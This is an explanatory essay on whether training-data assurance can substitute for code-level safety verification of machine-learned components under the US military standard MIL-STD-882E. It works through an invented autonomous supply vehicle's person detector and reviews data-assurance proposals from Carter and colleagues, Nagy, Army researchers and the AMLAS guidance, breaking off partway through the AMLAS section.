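# Training data assurance as a substitute for code-level safety verification

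## What code-level verification shows, and why it fails for learned components

Training data assurance means gathering evidence that the data used to train a learned component is correct, complete, representative and controlled enough for its role in safety. A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers ordinarily check safety software by reading its code and testing it against written requirements, but a learned component has no code that states what it should do. Some safety engineers therefore propose checking which situations the training examples include, whether the answers paired with them are right, and where the examples came from. The proposal matters to US weapons programs because the military's safety standard calls for code analysis of the software that can do the most harm.

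Consider an unmanned ground vehicle that hauls supplies along the tracks of a military base. A learned component, the person detector, takes each picture from a forward-facing camera and outputs a box around every person it finds, along with a score between 0 and 1. A short piece of ordinary code applies the brakes based on the scores. Soldiers sometimes steer the vehicle by remote control, for instance when loading it. In driverless mode, nobody watches closely enough to step in and no second sensor backs up the camera, so if the detector misses someone on the track, the vehicle drives on.

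The vehicle is invented, but Navy engineers have worked with a similar case. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) describes two imaginary robots that walk through a town with hazardous packages. A neural network uses color and infrared images to steer each robot over the last stretch, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

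### How the military standard grades software

The rules for such a vehicle come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the first change to that text. Military organizations still base local rules on the standard. AEDC (2026), an Air Force test complex, kept the five software categories but labels them with letters instead of numbers, and it treats risks that the standard rates Serious as High.

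Safety verification starts with a hazard, a condition that could lead to an unplanned event (a mishap) that kills or injures people or damages equipment, property or the environment. For a mechanical part, engineers rate the hazard by the mishap's severity and probability, and they can measure the failure rate of a part such as a brake valve. But the Department of Defense concedes that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. Its method therefore sets probability aside at first and assesses how much control the software has over the dangerous hardware. In the conference talk *MIL-STD-882E*, Smith (2012) described the method in four steps: start with a hazard, judge the software's control over it, combine control with severity to determine which tasks the developer must do, and check whether anyone has completed them.

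Severity has four grades. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, the hospitalization of at least three people or a loss of $1 million or more. A marginal one could cause lost workdays or a loss of $100,000 or more, and negligible mishaps fall below those thresholds. Each grade also has a matching level of environmental harm.

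The software control category runs from 1 to 5. In category 1, autonomous, the software controls hazardous hardware and nothing else has a chance to detect a failure and step in. Category 2, semi-autonomous, leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene; it also takes in displays on which an operator must act at once. In category 3, redundant fault tolerant, the software issues a command that somebody or something else must complete, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition. Category 4 software merely informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid a mishap. Category 5 software has no safety impact. Control and severity together give the software criticality index:

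| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index is no estimate of risk. A 1 does not condemn a design; it means that the developer must put more work into analysis and testing. The index fixes the level of rigor, which is the minimum set of such tasks, and also the risk level that the program must record if it leaves them undone:

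| Index | Tasks | Risk level if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety-specific testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety-specific testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety-specific testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Low |
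| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no safety role | None |

Between index 2 and index 1 the list of tasks grows by a single item, code.

The supply vehicle gets the highest rating in both tables. A missed detection can kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. The detector and the braking code act alone, so the control category is 1 and the index is 1. Adding an independent mechanism with time to intervene would change the category to 2, but the index would still be 1. Reaching index 2 would require the greater redundancy of category 3, which the vehicle lacks.

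The developer must therefore analyze the code. If that analysis is missing, the standard requires the program manager to either pay for it or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk. A user representative must agree to that acceptance before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

### Tracing, reading and covering the code

MIL-STD-882E contains little detail on how to carry out its tasks. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes the same criticism of the standard's treatment of risk-rated measures, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. For software, the services have their own supplement, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). It breaks the level of rigor down into dozens of tasks, which a program may tailor if the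 buyer approves. It also recommends caution in quantitative fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that combine to produce a hazard. Engineers should assume that the software fails, by setting its failure probability to one, and then check what else would prevent the hazard.

Three of the techniques in the guide matter most here.

The first is requirements traceability, an unbroken chain of records from each hazard to the code and back. For the supply vehicle, the hazard is striking a person, and one cause is that no brake command goes out. The requirement that addresses this cause is that, in driverless mode, the vehicle shall brake when the detector reports a person. The records link the requirement to a module in the design, the module to particular lines of code, and the requirement to a test case whose result goes back into the hazard record. An auditor can follow the chain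 in either direction and find a requirement that nobody implemented, or code with no corresponding requirement. The chain cannot show that the requirements were the right ones, which is a serious limit because the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities regard missing, ambiguous or incorrect requirements as the main cause of software defects.

Code review supplements the links. At the highest level of rigor, the guide calls for detailed walkthroughs and inspections of safety-critical code. Reviewers check whether the programmer interpreted the requirement correctly, whether the timing is right, whether the code contains dead or unused parts or unintended functions, and whether two processes can corrupt data they share. A careful reviewer can find a fault that occurs once in a million runs and that tests are unlikely to trigger. But a review depends on the reviewer's skill, and it compares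 the code with the requirement, not with conditions on the track.

The remaining technique is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code and its decision logic the tests have exercised. The guide requires more coverage as the index goes from 3 to 1. At index 3, the tests must run every statement. Index 2 adds condition/decision coverage, in which each condition (a single true-or-false item) and each decision (the whole expression that the conditions make up) must take both values. Index 1 adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision while the other conditions stay fixed.

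The braking rule makes a small example. Let P mean that the detector reports a person, M that the vehicle is in driverless mode, and E that somebody has pressed the emergency stop. The rule is:

brake = (P and M) or E

Three conditions have eight combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | P | M | E | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | brake |
| 2 | false | true | false | no brake |
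| 3 | true | false | false | no brake |
| 4 | true | false | true | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in P, and their results differ, so P alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for M, and tests 3 and 4 show it for E. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For twenty conditions, the minimum is 21 tests instead of 1,048,576.

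Suppose the programmer typed "and" where "or" belongs, so that the code brakes only if P, M and E are all true. Two tests, one with everything true and one with everything false, satisfy condition/decision coverage, and the faulty code passes both. Test 1 exposes the error because the vehicle fails to brake when a person is on the track and nobody has pressed the emergency stop. Catching errors like this justifies the extra testing that MC/DC requires.

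MC/DC does not catch every mistake, even in a rule this short. Suppose that the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote P and (M or E). This code gives the correct result in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. Yet the emergency stop now works only when the detector reports a person. A different fourth test, with P false and both M and E true, would also have satisfied MC/DC and would have caught the mistake. A reviewer who checked the code against the requirement would have caught it too, which is a good reason to require both review and MC/DC.

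Coverage also doesn't reveal missing code. If the requirements contain no rule for a camera blinded by mud, the tests can reach 100 percent coverage without including that case. In all four tests, the tester sets P to true or false and watches the brakes, so the tests don't check whether the detector sets P to true when a person is there.

### What training produces

The detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. Its basic unit, called a neuron, takes in numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant *b* and replaces a negative total with zero:

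*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The first layer of neurons processes the picture's brightness values, later layers process the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the boxes and scores. Such a detector can have millions of weights, and no engineer chooses their values.

Training chooses them. The developer collects pictures and attaches a label to each, which is the correct answer: "person," for example, with a box around the person. The weights start out random. The training program runs a picture through the network, compares the output with the label and computes a loss *L*, a number that grows with the error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

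new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After many repetitions, the outputs come close to the labels.

Developers divide their data into three parts. They use training data to adjust the network's weights. They use validation data to choose among versions of the network, decide when to stop training, or set the score above which a box counts as a person. They hold back test data until the end, because a network can do well on pictures used to develop it and badly on new ones. If they change the network after seeing the test results, the test data has become validation data and they need a fresh test set.

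Testing is therefore still possible for learned components, at least in some form. A program can still run the detector on thousands of new pictures and on the vehicle itself. The problem is the other half of what index 1 requires.

### Why the usual code evidence says little about the detector

The inference engine, the program that runs a trained network on the vehicle, is short and repetitive compared with the behavior it produces. Its core consists of loops that multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero, and every picture goes through the same loops. The only decision in the neuron formula is whether the total is negative, and that decision has a single condition. One picture passes through thousands of neurons, and in practice some totals are negative and others positive. A single photograph of an empty track can therefore give this core complete statement coverage and complete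 MC/DC.

If the trained weights were replaced with random ones, the code and tests would stay the same and the coverage report would still show 100 percent, but the detector could no longer tell a soldier from a fence post. Coverage is therefore no evidence of how well the detector works, since it is the same for a good detector and a useless one. Coverage worked for the braking rule because each branch of the code corresponded to a difference that mattered, such as driverless mode or remote control. The network has no branch for the difference between a person and a bush, because that difference is spread over the weights.

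The standard's definitions follow the Department of Defense in counting as software both computer instructions and the computer data that enable a computer to perform its functions. On a plain reading, that includes the weights, which contain the safety-critical behavior. A program would therefore have difficulty arguing that the weights are only data and that the code analysis is finished once reviewers have read the loops.

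Reviewing a network's weights as if they were code does not work. Under the guide, a reviewer checks whether the programmer interpreted the requirement correctly, but a weight of 0.0137 in the ninth layer is just the value reached when training stopped, and its effect depends on all the other weights. Traceability fails at the same point. A reviewer can trace the hazard to the requirement that the vehicle brake for people, and that requirement to the detector as a whole, but no further, because no group of weights corresponds to "people who are crouching" in the way that a line of code corresponds to the emergency stop.

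A more basic problem is the specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe verification as comparing what a system does with a specification, which may list the correct output for each input or give the rules of computation. A braking rule has such a specification. For a detector, developers choose a dataset and a training objective, which imply the desired behavior but don't state it. Kroll and Berzins ask what one is then supposed to verify the detector against.

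Nagy and Sivapragasam point out that testing every input is possible in theory for some learned designs, but would take too much computing time for almost any system, even a small one. A grayscale image of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, and the vehicle's camera takes far larger pictures in color.

They go further and hold that existing methods cannot analyze a trained system at all, so a developer probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function with catastrophic potential. The first claim is a little too strong. Kroll and Berzins discuss techniques that bound a system's behavior and support the claim that anything within the bounds is safe, though they warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate. This objection makes little difference to the practical conclusion, because a bound on how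 far the score can move when the picture gets slightly darker is useful but does not establish that the detector finds people.

The gap may also begin below index 1. In a list of questions for the Navy's ordnance safety office, Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what an analysis of architecture or design, let alone code, would mean when the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works. Index 2 requires an analysis of design, and the joint guide already calls for condition/decision coverage at that level. A detector with more safeguards around it would need less code evidence, but the evidence still required would be just as uninformative.

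### The ordinary code that remains

Part of a learned system can still be reviewed. A good deal of ordinary code surrounds the weights, and errors in that code can be deadly.

The braking rule and the code that checks that the camera is still sending pictures, for example, are both conventional software, and the full set of index 1 tasks applies to them unchanged.

Preprocessing is the code that prepares a picture for the network by resizing it, rescaling the brightness values and putting the color channels in order. Suppose the training program stored colors as red, green, blue and the vehicle's software delivers them as blue, green, red. The software runs without crashing, but the detector receives pictures unlike any in its training data and may miss people it found reliably in the laboratory. A reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing the two pieces of code, and an engineer can test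 for it by running the same picture through both and comparing the outputs.

The inference engine deserves the same attention, even though test coverage of its code doesn't measure how well the system detects people. Engineers can check its arithmetic against a second implementation with the same weights and look for memory errors. They can also measure whether it always finishes before the next picture arrives, which matters because detecting a person half a second late may be no better than missing them. Several of the review questions from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities fit the engine well, particularly those on concurrent processing and multi-core processors.

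The training pipeline is the code that loads the data, divides it, computes the loss and saves the weights. Whether this code needs rigor of its own is another open question on the Navy list, perhaps because it never runs on the vehicle. There is a strong case that it does. Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding mirror images. If the pipeline flips the images but not the bounding boxes, the network trains on thousands of examples that label an empty patch of ground as a person. No reviewer will see the fault in the trained weights, but someone reading the pipeline code could spot the missing line in minutes. The joint guide provides some basis for checking this code, since it requires a safety plan to cover the validation and approval of tools used in developing safety-significant software.

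Suppose the developer of the supply vehicle does all of this well. The braking rule has full MC/DC and has been carefully reviewed, the color channels match, the inference engine is accurate and on time, and the pipeline flips its boxes correctly. The program then has good evidence that the vehicle runs the trained network faithfully and that training ran as the developers intended. It has no code evidence that the network reports a soldier kneeling beside the track at dusk. For that part of an index 1 function, the standard still requires an analysis that nobody knows how to perform on weights, and without it the program must record a High risk.

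## The case that data assurance can make up for lost code evidence

A developer who cannot analyze a network's weights can still analyze the examples used to train it. H. Glenn Carter, Alexander Chan, Chris Vinegar and Jason Rupert based a proposal on this idea in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023). The US Army's Aviation and Missile Center funded their work, though it is not Army policy. The proposal concerns aircraft, which have their own software standards, but the same evidence is missing for the supply vehicle.

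Aviation standards call for two layers of software requirements. A high-level requirement might be that the vehicle shall brake for people in driverless mode. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Engineers normally keep links in both directions between the layers, but they can't do this for a trained model because training bypasses the low-level requirements.

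Carter and colleagues propose to make up for the lost code evidence with data assurance and learning assurance. They apply data assurance to the training, validation and test data, all of which must represent the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the system must work, such as terrain, light and weather. Learning assurance is evidence that training went properly and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. It also covers how the model behaves when an input resembles nothing in its training data.

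The argument is that if training examples serve as low-level requirements, engineers should treat them like requirements by deriving them from hazards, checking them, controlling changes to them and recording where they fall short.

Carter and colleagues claim that data assurance and learning assurance together compensate for the lost code evidence, and they consider both necessary. They also keep the usual work on requirements and implementation, with some changes. In their view, this would only let certifiers begin to consider learned components for safety-critical flight. However, they develop only data assurance and leave learning assurance to later papers.

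### Configuration data as a precedent

Safety engineers already have reason to examine some data as carefully as code. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, defines configuration data in its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) as data that adapts a general software system to one particular use. An air traffic system, for example, needs the positions of the airways and airports in its own airspace.

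Wrong configuration data can destroy an aircraft. SCSC (2024) describes the loss of an MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, in Nevada in December 2012. The military had converted its ground control station from another model, the MQ-1, and the throttle settings were wrong for the Reaper. Any throttle position short of fully forward commanded reverse thrust. The aircraft stalled and crashed, costing more than $9 million. The conversion checklist should have exposed the error, but it went undetected. A reviewer who read only the control program would have missed it too, because the fault was in the settings.

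The 2025 edition of the SCSC guidance includes a similar case from civil aviation. In March 2015 a Turkish Airlines A330 touched down at Kathmandu with its left main wheels off the runway. Its navigation database still contained coordinates for a planned change to the start of the runway, which a notice to pilots had since withdrawn. Those coordinates were also too far to the left. Another Turkish Airlines crew had reported the problem earlier that month, but nobody had corrected the database. The guidance also mentions what it calls unconfirmed reports that a software installation wiped engine calibration data from an Airbus A400M before a 2015 crash that killed four people.

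Under the guidance, developers treat data with much of the discipline that engineers apply to code. Following its six principles, they define data safety requirements that address hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them into smaller ones, and gather evidence that the data meets them. They also look for hazards in how the system uses its data, seek more confidence where the data contributes more to risk, and repeat the work after changes. Each dataset has a data safety assurance level, which indicates how rigorously the developer must demonstrate properties such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness.

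According to the SCSC guidance, engineers cannot convert software assurance levels directly into data levels, because data and software involve different kinds of risk and need different remedies. Engineers therefore cannot determine how much work the person detector's dataset needs from its MIL-STD-882E index of 1 alone.

The precedent partly supports Carter and colleagues, because it is good evidence that data can need safety work of its own. But in these cases the work on data would have added to the code evidence, whereas Carter and colleagues want it to make up for missing code evidence. Configuration data is also easier to check. A surveyor can compare a runway's true position with the number in the database, and an engineer can work out what the software will do with a wrong number. A picture of a soldier has no such fixed effect, because training combines it with thousands of others.

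SCSC acknowledges that a self-driving car may face an effectively infinite range of situations, which any dataset can only approximate. Rare and dangerous cases may never appear in recorded data, and recreating them may be too risky or expensive. Developers can add artificial examples, but too many of them may make the system worse in ordinary conditions.

### Data hazard analysis, step by step

The most developed part of Carter and colleagues' proposal is data hazard analysis, which examines how gaps or errors in a dataset could lead to a hazard through the trained model. It begins before data collection, so that the hazards determine what data to collect.

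The starting point is the functional hazard assessment, an ordinary safety document that lists what each function does, how it could fail and what harm would follow. For example, one of the supply vehicle's functions is to find people on the track. It could fail by missing a person, and the result would be catastrophic.

Next, the team drafts data requirements, which are checkable statements of what the dataset must contain. The team also plans where the data will come from, and the plan should explain why each kind of data is needed.

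The team then carries out a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers normally do this for physical parts, such as a valve, by asking how the part could fail and tracing the effect upward through the system. In a data FMEA they do the same for attributes of the data, such as posture or light level, and for its sources, such as a camera or a simulator. They ask what would happen to the trained model if an attribute were absent, wrong or rare, and whether the result could contribute to a hazard.

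Few teams could think of every way a picture can mislead a detector. Carter and colleagues therefore point to CV-HAZOP, a list of computer vision hazards that Oliver Zendel and colleagues published in 2017. A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, is a structured review in which experts apply guide words such as "no," "more" and "less" to each part of a system. Each of the list's 1,469 entries gives a location, a guide word, the consequences and the risk. Carter and colleagues suggest adding the expected effect on the trained model and, once there is enough data, its probability.

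An entry for the supply vehicle could look like this. It is invented and does not come from the CV-HAZOP list:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Light falling on the scene |
| Guide word | Less |
| Consequence in the picture | At dusk, a kneeling soldier's outline merges with the bushes |
| Expected effect on the detector | The score stays too low and no box appears |
| Hazard | The vehicle does not brake and strikes the soldier |
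| Severity | Catastrophic |

From this entry the team could derive a data requirement:

*The training data shall contain at least 3,000 pictures, and the test data at least 1,000, of kneeling, sitting or lying people between sunset and full darkness. The pictures shall come from the vehicle's own model of camera, at distances of 5 to 40 meters, on at least 20 evenings and at three or more bases. Two people shall check every label.*

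The number of evenings matters because 3,000 frames from one video would satisfy a simple count while containing little variety.

Data assurance again gives an auditor a chain to follow, from the hazard to the FMEA entry, to the data requirement, to a count of the pictures, and to the detector's test results on those pictures. This is the best argument for calling data assurance a replacement for traceability. As with the links between requirements and code, an auditor can use the chain to find a hazard that nobody has addressed or a batch of data with no stated purpose.

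After collecting the data, the team looks for gaps. Suppose it finds only 260 suitable pictures, all from two evenings at one base. It could collect more or create synthetic ones. It could also add a requirement to another part of the vehicle, such as that the software must block driverless mode when a light sensor's reading falls below a set level. This last option is attractive because it moves the problem back into ordinary code, which engineers know how to inspect. If a gap remains, the developer records it and reports it to the certification authority.

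A team that changes the data has to repeat part of this work. Carter and colleagues warn that even imperceptible changes can make a trained model behave unexpectedly. After an update, the team should review the data requirements, the safety requirements and the operational design domain, and revise the tests to match.

The weak point in the example is the number 3,000. An engineer can derive the need for pictures at dusk from the hazard, but the FMEA doesn't determine how many are enough. Carter and colleagues add a separate step, data verification, where the developer uses statistics to show that the dataset represents the operational design domain. They list about a dozen techniques and let developers choose others, because they consider doing the work more important than the choice of method. That is reasonable for a young field, but it gives a certifier little basis for rejecting a poor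 choice.

### The Navy's fourteen tasks

Nagy (2022) gives more definite instructions in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*. (A CDRL is the list of documents a contractor must deliver.) The Navy's ordnance safety office funded the two years of research behind them, which used the imaginary delivery robots. The project wrote software and a simulation for the robots, so its recommendations came from trying to build something.

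The resulting level of rigor for AI has 14 tasks. Nagy's slides for the same talk (2022) assign them to five stages of development: requirements (1), architecture (2), algorithm design (3), algorithm code (4), and test and evaluation (5).

| Task | What the developer does | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide whether the function counts as AI | 1 |
| 2 | Justify using AI instead of ordinary code | 1 |
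| 3 | Justify the degree of autonomy | 1 |
| 4 | Review good practice in AI development | 1, 2, 5 |
| 5 | Run the Training Set Alignment Test | 1, 2, 4 |
| 6 | Calculate the source-to-attribute ratios | 1, 2, 4 |
| 7 | Review how the dataset came about | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | Set aside random test data before developers use it | 1, 5 |
| 9 | Plan for missing and sparse data | 1, 3, 5 |
| 10 | Tabulate correct and incorrect outputs by class | 3, 5 |
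| 11 | Plot how errors change with the decision threshold | 3, 4, 5 |
| 12 | Balance fit to the training data against performance on new data | 3 |
| 13 | Carry out a subsystem hazard analysis | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14 | Review good practice in algorithm development | 3, 4, 5 |

The opening tasks may show that a program does not need to do the rest. For Nagy, a function counts as AI if its developer must build it from approximations or from samples of a larger population. If the developer already has every possible input with its correct output, ordinary code is enough. The braking rule does not count as AI because it has only eight combinations of inputs. The person detector does, since no dataset could contain every picture its camera might take.

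The number of tasks depends on how much confidence the program needs. Level 1 uses all 14 tasks in all five stages. Level 2 leaves out the code stage, level 3 also leaves out algorithm design, and level 4 also leaves out architecture. Level 5 keeps only the first four tasks. The upper levels follow the pattern of MIL-STD-882E, in which code analysis also separates index 1 from index 2.

The work at the code stage is different, however. Where the military standard calls for an analysis of the code, Nagy's developers measure the finished training set, review how it was produced, study the model's errors and analyze hazards. This is the most literal form of the substitution. Like Carter and colleagues, though, Nagy does not rely on data alone, since tasks 10 to 12 examine the trained model's performance.

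### Scoring a training set

The Training Set Alignment Test compares the attributes a dataset should emphasize with those it does emphasize. Experts first choose *n* attributes and grade them by importance, giving *m* to the most important, *m* − 1 to the next, and so on. The developer then counts how often each attribute occurs in the training data and grades them on the same scale, with *m* for the most frequent.

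Here is an invented example for the person detector, with five attributes and a scale that ends at 10:

| Attribute | Grade for importance | Share of pictures of people | Grade for frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and shoulders | 10 | 96% | 10 |
| Legs | 9 | 71% | 8 |
| Arms | 8 | 60% | 6 |
| Helmet | 7 | 90% | 9 |
| Backpack | 6 | 64% | 7 |

The helmet stands out because the experts ranked it fourth, but it is the second most common attribute in the data. The detector could learn to look for helmets and miss a bareheaded mechanic. This gives the developer a reason to collect more pictures of people without helmets.

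Nagy condenses the comparison into a single score out of 10. In the robot project, the data had 17 attributes and five classes, each a step in a delivery, such as loading the truck or handing over the package. For the truck-loading class, the team compared a designed experiment's ranking of the attributes with how often simulations used each one, and the score was 8.3. Nagy considers a perfect match unrealistic and suggests that a score above 5.0, or perhaps 7.5, might be reasonable to expect.

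The test is limited because it compares only the order of the attributes. If every share in the table above except the first were divided by 100, the order would stay the same, so the grades and the score would too, but legs would appear in fewer than one picture in a hundred.

The source-to-attribute ratios, which Nagy calls StAR-n, bring proportions back in. Experts divide the attributes into primary ones, on which the model mainly depends, and secondary or lower ones that help when the primary ones are unavailable. For each class, the developer calculates two ratios:

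σ = number of primary attributes ÷ number of all attributes

δ = number of primary instances ÷ number of all instances

An instance is one training example, such as a picture of a person. Suppose the experts list 12 attributes of a person and regard four as primary, including the head and shoulders. Then σ is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. If 36,000 of the 40,000 pictures of people show the primary attributes, δ is 0.90. The detector can learn to recognize a soldier whose upper body is hidden behind a crate only from the remaining 4,000 pictures.

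The developer plots the two ratios as a point on a ten-by-ten grid, which the project colored during the requirements stage according to how well each region reflects the conditions of use. If the point falls in the green zone, the developer must provide evidence of the data, the model's success rates and the alignment score. In the yellow zone, the developer must also justify why the model can still handle the unexpected. In the red zone, the developer must meet both of these requirements and explain who or what will supervise the model when unexpected events occur. The supply vehicle could not meet the supervision requirement in driverless mode without a design change, because nothing supervises the detector in that mode.

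Nagy shows no link between either measure and failures in use. The thresholds of 5.0 and 7.5 are suggestions, and each project colors its own grid. An experiment could test the alignment score by training one type of detector on datasets with scores of 5, 7 and 9, then counting the people that each version misses. Without such a result, a score of 8.3 measures only agreement with the experts' ranking. Task 9 relates more closely to performance because it sets required success rates for different mixtures of attributes. A developer would have to report, for example, how often the detector finds people when only secondary attributes are visible.

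Nagy also accepts that the tasks can prepare a model for known facts, expected variations and missing inputs, but not for complete surprises. Deep networks can fail badly when surprised, and Nagy expects surprises in any war because intelligence is never fully accurate.

### The Army's measures of data quality

The Army's Armaments Center looked for measures that would fit its existing safety work. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues (2024), in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, describe the first phase of its project with OptTek Systems, a company, and the University of Alabama in Huntsville. They take six measures of data quality from a study by Budach and colleagues. Each runs from 0 to 1:

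| Measure | What it would mean for the person detector |
|---|---|
| Consistent representation | The dataset does not use both "person" and "human" for the same thing |
| Completeness | No recorded values are missing |
| Feature accuracy | The input values are true, with no corrupted pictures |
| Target accuracy | The labels are right |
| Uniqueness | The dataset does not repeat the same picture |
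| Target class balance | Pictures with and without people occur in similar numbers |

These measures are easier to calculate than anything in Nagy's scheme, but they mostly describe how clean a dataset is. A collection of sharp, correctly labeled pictures, half of them showing people, could score 1 on all six measures even if every picture was taken before noon. "Completeness" here means that no values are missing from the records, whereas Carter and colleagues use it to mean that the data includes the conditions in which the system will work. The supply vehicle needs the second kind of completeness far more.

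The project by Werner and colleagues developed methods for deliberately damaging a dataset until it reaches a chosen quality value, which gives developers a way to connect quality with performance. A developer could corrupt labels until target accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.90, retrain the detector and count how many more people it misses. The study by Budach and colleagues also examined how the six measures affect the performance of learning algorithms. Such experiments are a firmer basis than experts' judgment, although lower performance in an experiment does not establish how likely an accident on a track would be.

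The project's other main measure is a safety score, an idea from Salman and colleagues. Ordinary accuracy is the share of correct answers, so a missed person counts no more than a needless stop. The safety score weights each outcome by its cost. A weighted accuracy of this kind can take the form:

score = (*w*₁TP + *w*₂TN) ÷ (*w*₁TP + *w*₂TN + *w*₃FP + *w*₄FN)

TP is the number of people found, TN the number of scenes correctly classified as empty, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of people missed. Experts set the weights by estimating the cost of each outcome and dividing it by the sum of the four costs.

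Two detectors might be tested on 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 contain a person. Detector A misses 50 people and raises 50 false alarms. Detector B misses 10 people and raises 90 false alarms. Both make 100 errors, so both are 99 percent accurate. If each correct answer has a weight of 1, each false alarm 2 and each missed person 96, the weighted accuracy is 0.67 for detector A and 0.90 for detector B. Detector B scores higher because it misses fewer people, which is the difference that matters to a soldier on the track.

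The result depends heavily on the penalty assigned to each kind of error. If the penalty for missing a person is 16 instead of 96, the scores become 0.92 and 0.97, and detector A looks almost as good. Werner and colleagues propose basing the penalties on the severity and probability criteria in MIL-STD-882E to reduce the role of opinion. Those criteria can establish that a death is worse than a needless stop, but somebody still has to decide how many times worse it is.

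More importantly, the safety score comes from the outputs of a trained model, so it belongs to learning assurance and is not data evidence. The same applies to another of the project's methods, which searches for inputs that make a model break a safety condition. In a driving simulation, the project's software found maneuvers by a lead car that made the car behind, which a network was steering, hit it or leave the road. The software found these failures by searching in simulation, not by inspecting the training data.

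Werner and colleagues accept that data quality also depends on the model. Citing work by Foroni and by Biessmann, they report that nobody can fully evaluate training data quality without considering how the trained model performs. The same flaw may ruin one algorithm and barely affect another. An assessor therefore can't tell whether a 2 percent label error rate is safe until someone trains a detector on those labels and tests it.

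If engineers can judge training data only by testing the model, much of the data evidence is not independent of the test evidence. This weakens the claim that data assurance can replace code analysis, which can find faults that tests miss.

Testing can miss gaps in coverage because the training, validation and test data usually come from the same collection of pictures. If nobody photographed kneeling soldiers at dusk, all three sets lack them, and the detector can get excellent test results even if it can't detect them. An engineer who compares the collection with the hazards can find that gap before training begins.

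## The case that data evidence is one part of a larger safety argument

Even a dataset with no gaps can't establish how well a particular network performs after training. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) therefore treat data as one of several kinds of evidence that a safety argument needs. They argue that good data makes it possible to train a model that meets its safety requirements, but that data alone can't guarantee the model will meet them.

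The AMLAS method produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The level of rigor in MIL-STD-882E is a list of tasks, whereas a safety case also has to explain why their results support the conclusion. Its writers start with a broad claim, such as that the supply vehicle's person detector meets its safety requirements on the tracks of the base. They then divide it into narrower claims until a test result or a record directly supports each one.

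### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | Work | Example for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Assign safety requirements to the learned component | The detector must report people early enough for the vehicle to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for the model | A minimum share of people found within 40 meters, in any posture |
| 3. Data management | Specify, gather and check the data | Pictures of kneeling soldiers at dusk |
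| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | Compare several networks and score thresholds |
| 5. Model verification | Test the chosen model independently | A separate team tries to make the detector miss people |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test the whole system | Drive the vehicle toward dummies on a closed track |

Developers may go through the stages several times. If the detector fails in stage 5 when the sun is low, they may have to return to stage 3 for more pictures or to stage 2 for a better requirement.

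Stage 2 is harder than it looks because an instruction to "identify pedestrians" is too vague for a network that outputs boxes. In one example, Hawkins and colleagues turn it into a rule that no box may be more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. Each model needs requirements for performance, such as the share of pedestrians it finds, and for robustness, meaning how well it handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data.

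The team writes data requirements only after that, and AMLAS sorts them into four kinds. Relevance means that the data matches the conditions of use. The supply vehicle needs pictures taken from the height of its own camera, because drone footage would show people from the wrong angle. Completeness means that the data covers how those conditions vary, such as in light, weather and posture. Accuracy means that labels and measurements are right, so labelers need a rule for where the box ends when a crate hides a soldier's legs.

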